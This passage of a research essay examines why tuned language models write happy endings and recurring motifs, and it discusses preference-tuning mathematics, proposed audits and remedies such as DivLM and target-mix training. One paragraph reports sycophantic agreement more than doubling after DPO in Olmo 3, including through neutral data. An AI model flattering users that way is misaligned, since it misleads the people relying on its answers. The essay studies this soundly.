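The three names are far more common in the post-training stories than in the novels or the pretraining fiction, which suggests they come from post-training. But they are still much rarer there than in the models' own stories. "Lighthouse" is about 300 times as common in the models' stories as in the post-training stories, and "keeper" is slightly rarer in the post-training stories than in the pretraining fiction. The amateur Reddit stories that Hamilton and Mimno checked used the words at about the same rates as the novels.

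In Olmo 3's post-training data, the share of stories with at least one of the words rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the SFT stories came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and much of that material was fan fiction, crude humour or adult content. Only 2.6% of the stories from WildChat contained any of the words.

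Frequency alone therefore does not explain the habit. About 3.8% of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contained one of the words, so a model that simply reproduced its data would write about lighthouses only occasionally. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training a model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content leaves it with the safest stories from its training data. That might favour mild plots as well as mild settings, but they did not test the idea.

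The formula from Shapira and colleagues suggests a different explanation, in which tuning amplifies a modest preference among judges. Raising a trait from 3.0% of stories to 88.3% multiplies its odds by about 240. With β at 10, a reward gap of 0.55 would produce that increase, and this gap corresponds to judges picking the story with the lighthouse about 63% of the time. The 11 words would then appear in about 5% of the rejected stories in the preference data, compared with 8.0% of the preferred ones. This calculation is rough because the 88.3% covers four models and very short requests. The prediction would be easy to check, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred stories, and nobody has yet counted the words in the rejected ones.

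The study traces words, and the same word can appear in happy and sad plots. A lighthouse keeper, for example, can be reunited with a lost daughter or drown in a storm. Still, the study shows that a trait can be rare at every stage of training and common in the finished model, so a modest share of happy endings in the preference data would not prove that the data had little effect.

### The missing audit

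A study of endings would have readers, or a judge model that had passed a test against readers' ratings, rate how happily each story in a pair ends without knowing which one was preferred. Only mixed pairs, in which one story ends more happily than the other, can show whether the preferences favour happier endings. The table below shows a possible result for 1,000 pairs.

| Pair | Number |
|---|---|
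| Both stories end happily | 330 |
| Both end unhappily | 220 |
| One of each, happy story preferred | 250 |
| One of each, unhappy story preferred | 200 |

In this example, 58% of the preferred stories and 53% of the rejected ones end happily, a difference that few people would notice by reading. Among pairs in which only one story ends happily, that story is preferred 250 times for every 200 times it is rejected. A reward model that learned only this preference about endings would score happy endings higher by ln(250/200), or 0.22. In the ideal case, that would raise the share of happy endings from 55% to 66% with β at 2, and to 92% with β at 10.

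The audit would need to be large, because even a three-point lean matters. With 450 mixed pairs, the margin of error on the happy stories' 56% win rate is nearly five points. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 4,300 mixed pairs, which would mean labelling some 9,500 pairs if 45% were mixed. LitBench has several times that many pairs. The preference data for Olmo 3 would yield around 3,000 mixed pairs and a margin just under two points.

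Counting how often happy stories win can mislead even in a large sample, because reward models learn from the odds of winning. Suppose happy stories get 56% of the votes against unhappy ones in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth because the unhappy story is outstanding. They would win 51% of all votes, yet Shapira and colleagues show that the reward would lean slightly against them. Having many readers vote on each pair in a subset of the data would reveal cases like this.

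The researchers would also have to separate the effect of a happy ending from the effects of completeness and length. A finished story will usually beat an unfinished one, and an unfinished story can't end happily, so they should compare only finished stories and control for length. The cleanest check would be to write a happy and an unhappy ending of similar quality for each of several hundred openings and score both with existing reward models, much as Shapira and colleagues did with agreeing and correcting replies.

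A preference for happy stories in the pairs would be only a correlation, so the researchers would need to retrain the model to test whether it causes the happier endings. In the example, they could remove 50 of the pairs in which the happy story won, leaving 200 wins on each side, and repeat preference tuning from the same SFT checkpoint. They would train a control model on the original data with 50 mixed pairs removed at random. If the control still wrote more happy endings than the SFT checkpoint but the model trained on the balanced data did not, the preference for happy stories in the pairs would be the cause.

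*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced several biases of reward models, such as favouring lists and long answers, to their training data. It then added pairs in which the rejected answer had the favoured feature, and retrained the models. Their average miscalibration, meaning their disagreement with human preferences, fell by 6.9%, and a measure of how far they over-favoured the features fell by 10.6%. These gains are modest for a method that targeted known biases, so training on a balanced set of stories might reduce a bonus for happy endings without removing it.

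Other biases can also appear after one is removed. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model for counselling conversations with about 15,000 extra preference pairs aimed at the bad habits they had found, but the next language model they trained against it developed mostly different ones. Similarly, a story model no longer rewarded for weddings might turn to tender prose, and a researcher would have to check the mood of its stories as well as their outcomes to notice the change.

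The preference data for Olmo 3 shows how a balanced model could still write too many happy endings. In about half of its pairs, the preferred answer is the one from the larger of two models, chosen without a judge comparing the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and that training on the unjudged pairs alone produced more of it than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

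According to the paper's title, the habit can be passed on through neutral data. If the same is true of happy endings, a model could learn them from pairs that have nothing to do with how stories end, because the preferred answers came from a model that writes happy endings. An audit of endings in such data would show no lean towards happy ones. To detect this effect, the researchers would need another pair of training runs with the same prompts but with preferred answers from a model that ends its stories unhappily more often.

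## Whether tuned models can still write unhappy endings, and what changes the default

Suppose a model writes happy endings when nobody specifies the outcome. If it writes a sad ending on request, with the hero dead and the family in ruins, training has changed only its default. If it still adds consolation, such as a forgiving letter and a sunrise after the hero's death, training may have damaged its ability to write tragedy.

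Tuning may have changed a model's default ending or removed its ability to write unhappy ones. Either way, the prompt "Write a story" should produce mostly happy endings, so counting endings from such prompts can't distinguish the two. If tuning changed only the default, the model should write unhappy endings on request about as reliably as happy ones, and about as reliably as it did before tuning. If the model lost the ability, it should fail more often when asked for unhappy endings, and more explicit instructions should help only partly. The comparison with a checkpoint from before tuning is necessary because the model may never have been good at tragedy.

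### Prompts that name an arc

Tian and colleagues tried explicit instructions on GPT-4 in 2024. In one version, GPT-4 wrote an outline and expanded it into a story. In the other, the prompt also specified a story arc, the number of major rises and falls, and the protagonist's situation at the start and end. Annotators compared sets of stories from the two versions without knowing which was which. They judged the sets with specified arcs more diverse overall in 68% of comparisons and the plain sets more diverse in 23%, a difference the researchers report as a 45% improvement.

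The sample was probably only 22 comparisons, since every percentage in the results fits that total. Some of the gain was also inevitable, because the prompt specified different arcs for the stories. But the annotators also found more variety in themes (64% against 5%) and types of conflict (55% against 5%), which the prompt had not specified.

The researchers also found that GPT-4 produced the arc they had asked for 54% of the time on average. They concluded that it struggles with some kinds of plot, including negative ones. Six of the seven arcs form mirror-image pairs, which allow a fairer comparison of happy and unhappy endings.

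| Arc that ends high | Success | Mirror image that ends low | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | 57% | Riches to rags | 33% |
| Man in a hole | 71% | Icarus | 67% |
| Cinderella | 33% | Oedipus | 64% |

The steady fall was much harder for GPT-4 than the steady rise, as the lost-ability account predicts. In the last pair, however, the arc with the unhappy ending was easier, and the two column averages are almost equal (54% and 55%). GPT-4 used the Oedipus arc in only 1.7% of its stories when nobody asked for it. On these figures, most of its avoidance of unhappy endings was a default that an instruction could override.

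The test was not designed to detect softening, though. A story counted as a success only if its whole shape matched, so a failed "riches to rags" story might still have ended in ruin after a brief recovery. The test also didn't compare GPT-4 with an earlier checkpoint, so the low score for steady falls could reflect a weakness the model always had.

### When training removes the ability

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) showed that training can damage an ability as well as shift a default. The experiments used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, not fiction. Each question had two reasonable answers that expressed opposite cultural values, such as putting the individual or the group first, and there were six such pairs of values. For each side of each pair, the researchers used SFT to train a copy each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1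 and Gemma 4 to always choose that side. They repeated the training with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with RLHF on Llama.

At intervals they tested each copy on new questions with three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt showed the copy's default. A second prompt described one of the values and told the model to answer accordingly, which showed whether users could still steer it. A third asked only which answer expressed the value, to test whether the model could recognise it.

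Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steering them with a prompt that asked for a particular side worked well at first but became less effective as training went on, and in Llama its success fell to near zero. When steering failed, the model gave the trained answer even if the prompt asked for the other side. DPO and RLHF also made the models favor the trained side and respond less to steering, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model made steering worse.

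Dierking and colleagues distinguish models that fail to identify the answer the user wants from models that identify it but don't give it. Most failures were of the first kind. In fiction, that would be a model that adds a sunrise because it can no longer detect that the sunrise makes the ending less bleak. Results from Tian and colleagues hint at weak recognition. GPT-4 identified the arc of a synopsis correctly less often than people did, though well above the one in seven expected from guessing. But that experiment didn't include an earlier checkpoint either, so nobody knows whether tuning made recognition worse.

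There are reasons to expect less damage in fiction. The researchers made the training in these experiments completely one-sided to isolate the effect, not to imitate commercial practice. Ordinary post-training also rewards the model for complying with many specific requests. A model that is sometimes asked for a tragedy, and scores well for writing one, is more likely to keep the skill. Free writing also declined later than multiple choice. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although that ability declined too with more training.

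The loss was also easy to repair. When the researchers briefly trained the final Llama checkpoints on recognition questions for both sides, recognition and steering both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the default changed little. Some of the improvement may have come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Still, the result suggests that a model can keep an ability that ordinary prompts no longer bring out. A similar experiment for fiction would train a model to tell which of two endings leaves the protagonist worse off, then test whether it follows requests for tragedy more faithfully.

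### Choosing events from a list

Researchers can also study defaults by having models plan stories but not write them, which separates what the models favour from how well they write. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a list of 200 story elements and asked each model to pick the 20 most useful for writing a story. Fifty of the elements were events, and the rest concerned style, character and setting. The main experiment had 2,880 runs, each with the list in a new random order.

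Ten of the events describe a character taking a new direction in life, and the researchers had labelled each as positive, negative or neutral. In one positive event, a character returns home after years abroad in search of peace. In one negative event, a character inherits a shop under family pressure and feels their own desires fade. The models picked positive events 2.06 times as often as they would have by choosing evenly among the ten, negative events 0.32 times as often, and neutral events 0.24 times as often.

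A single event accounts for nearly half of the positive picks, so the preference for good fortune may be weaker than it looks. In that event, a friend's confession upends everything and compels a character to seek "an unimaginable truth", which could turn out well or badly. Without it, the models still chose each remaining positive event four to five times as often as each negative one. But one of the four negative events is a planned suicide, which safety training may lead models to avoid. The models chose neutral events even less often than negative ones, so they may have been avoiding dull events as well as sad ones.

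The models most favoured events in which a character comes to understand something, which fits Russell and colleagues' finding that models often resolve the plots of finished stories through inner understanding. They also picked competitive relationships only a third as often as expected, in line with the shortage of conflict that Li and colleagues found in Olmo's finished stories.

All of these choices concern events that could come at any point in a story, not endings. Jung and colleagues tested no base models and did not give the list to human writers, who might also pick the hopeful events. We therefore can't tell from these results whether tuning caused the preference.

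In a follow-up, *Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choices varied between runs. GPT-5's varied least, and two of its lists of 20 typically shared about nine elements, compared with three for Qwen and two for random lists. The researchers then told GPT-5 to be either a hopeful writer who leaves readers uplifted or a cynical one who shows good intentions backfiring. Its choices moved in sharply different directions and were about equally consistent under both instructions.

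A paragraph of instructions redirected even the most rigid model, at least at the planning stage. This supports the changed-default account only weakly, because a model can plan a bleak story and then soften it in the writing. The study also did not report how positive or negative the chosen events were, and it did not measure endings.

### Changing the training

An instruction to write an unhappy ending works for only one story at a time. Several groups have tried to change what models write when the prompt leaves the outcome open. Their results are only indirect evidence of what causes positivity bias, because later training can undo a tendency regardless of which training stage produced it.

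In 2025, Chung and colleagues proposed changing DPO to give more weight to training pairs in which the preferred answer is unusual for its prompt. If this restored unhappy endings without lowering quality, it would show that preference tuning doesn't have to narrow the range of outcomes.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, retested that method and compared it with their own, called DivLM. They started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it further on 18 million tokens of fiction from Project Gutenberg and BookCorpus. This left a model that couldn't reliably follow instructions, so they calculated the difference between the weights (the adjustable numbers) of Meta's tuned and base versions and added part of it back:

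new weights = book-trained weights + s × (tuned weights − base weights)

When s is 0, the model has only the book training, and when s is 1, it also has everything that post-training added. They chose 0.6. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward variety in genre, style, tone and names across ten stories written from the same prompt, provided the stories met a minimum standard of quality.

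A judge model classified the tone of each story as humorous, sombre or neutral. The table shows how many of the three tones appeared, on average, in each set of ten stories, and the share of stories that the judge rated as complete.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Tones per ten stories | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's tuned version | 1.8 | 73% |
| DPO with a diversity term | 2.6 | 2% |
| Reward for variety, no book training | 1.8 | 99% |
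| Book training, no reward | 2.2 | 11% |
| Book training, then reward (DivLM) | 2.5 | 99% |

DPO with a diversity term produced the most varied tone but almost no finished stories. Human raters gave its stories 1.8 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.0 for DivLM. The developers of a competing method ran this retest on their own data, so the results may understate how well the technique can work.

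The most useful evidence about the cause comes from varying s. As Solati Dehkordi and Lampos increased s to add back more of the post-training, the stories became more complete and followed the prompt better, but they became less varied. The book training was the same throughout, so the loss of variety came from post-training and not from the text the model had learned from. Because the weight difference combines SFT with preference tuning, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to that loss.

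Training with the reward but without the books did not change the number of tones, even though the reward explicitly favoured variety in tone. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes from time to time, and the researchers suggest that the tuned model's range was too narrow for this to work. A default may therefore be hard to shift by further training even if a user can override it with one sentence.

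None of these measurements shows how the stories ended. The tone count also does not reflect proportions, so a set with eight humorous stories, one sombre and one neutral scores as highly as an even mixture of the three tones.

Fine-tuning on literary books is a related remedy. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that models write at an expert level after fine-tuning on high-quality books. Their main finding is about quality, and doesn't show whether book training also brings back unhappy endings. If it did, that would suggest the model still had the ability to write them, or could quickly relearn it from human examples.

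In 2025, Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, released Wayfarer, a model trained specifically to let things go wrong, after players complained that other models never let their characters fail or die. The complaints are consistent with a positivity bias, but they are anecdotal, and the characters may instead survive because models trained to be helpful help the player succeed. Wayfarer's release shows that a developer can train a model to produce bad outcomes, but not how often the model's stories end badly.

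The most direct remedy would be to set the share of unhappy endings as a training target. Dierking and colleagues worked out how to do this for opinions, and the same mathematics applies to endings. The developer chooses a target mix, and training then balances the reward against the distance from that mix. For happy and unhappy endings, the result is:

new odds = (odds from ordinary tuning)^(1−α) × (target odds)^α

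The setting α runs from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the result matches the target exactly. If ordinary tuning would produce 90% happy endings, the odds are 9 to 1. With a target of 50% and α at 0.5, the new odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, which means 75% happy endings. Raising α to 0.8 lowers the share to about 61%.

In the ideal case, the method changes only how often each kind of ending appears. Among the unhappy stories, the ones that ordinary tuning favoured remain the most likely, so the developer should be able to get more unhappy stories without lowering their quality. The method can also reduce the share of happy endings below its level before preference tuning, which the reward correction by Shapira and colleagues would not do.

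In practice, the researchers applied the target across all relevant prompts together. That suits fiction, because a story that opens in a hospice shouldn't have the same chance of ending well as one about a lost puppy. In two preliminary experiments on cultural values, the method moved the mix of opinions closer to the target. For stories, it would need a reliable detector of happy endings, as the reward correction would.

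### Whether readers want happy endings

Developers might reasonably object that if most people prefer happy endings, a model that writes them needs no fixing. Test audiences rejected the deaths in *Little Shop of Horrors*, and the romance genre depends on readers who want the couple to end up together.

Records of what people ask for offer some support. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English WildChat conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. About 34% involved a request for fiction. The researchers list happy endings among the things users often asked for, along with romance, time travel and vampires, but they did not count requests for happy or unhappy endings.

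One user began nearly the same scene thousands of times, often with a prompt that stopped in mid-sentence. In the scene, a schoolgirl from a video game goes into labour in a clubroom. In the example Gupta and colleagues quote, GPT-3.5 continued with calm friends, paramedics who came quickly and a healthy baby girl. The user had not specified that outcome, though a character in the prompt had already suggested calling an ambulance. The user may have repeated the scene because they enjoyed seeing it play out differently each time, or because the results kept disappointing them.

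Other people want darker material. One user in the same collection asked for a scene in which two heroes of a game turn out to be sadistic and power-hungry. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of emerging writers working with a model, one participant requested the scene of Walter Benjamin's suicide and another told the model to make a story "much more scary". Some of Tian and colleagues' annotators disliked straightforwardly positive plots, and one could not choose between two sets of stories because they found both sets' endings annoyingly positive. These annotators were experienced readers, so their taste may be unusual.

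An average over conversations would be a poor guide to what most users want. Two percent of the people who asked for fiction had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the whole collection came from about 10,000 users, so that 2% is at most around 200 people. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share involving fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. About half of the fiction conversations were fan fiction and more than a quarter were sexually explicit, so even an accurate count of requested endings would not represent readers of novels.

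Suppose better data showed that 60 of every 100 readers wanted a happy ending to a given story and 40 wanted an unhappy one. If the model had no information about individual readers, always writing the happy ending would satisfy 60 of them. Writing it at random 60% of the time would satisfy only 52 on average, because 36 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 would get the ending they wanted. For a single story, then, a slight average preference justifies a uniform default. Dierking and colleagues similarly call a narrow default a useful fallback, as long as the user can override it.

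The argument is weaker for someone who reads many stories. A reader who prefers a happy ending six times out of ten still wants other endings the rest of the time, and may enjoy the happy ones less if the outcome is never in doubt. Pairwise preference data can't capture this because each judgement compares only two stories. A better reward model for stories, such as the one Xia and colleagues trained, would have the same limitation if it scored each story separately.

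The 60 to 40 split also assumes that the prompt contains no clues about which ending the user wants, but prompts usually do. In the conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied, the median opening request for fiction was 103 words long, and many users specified characters, events and even the ending. For those users, the default matters less than whether the model follows the request. A happy default does little harm to a reader who asks for a tragedy and gets one, but a model that softens every tragedy is of no use to that reader.
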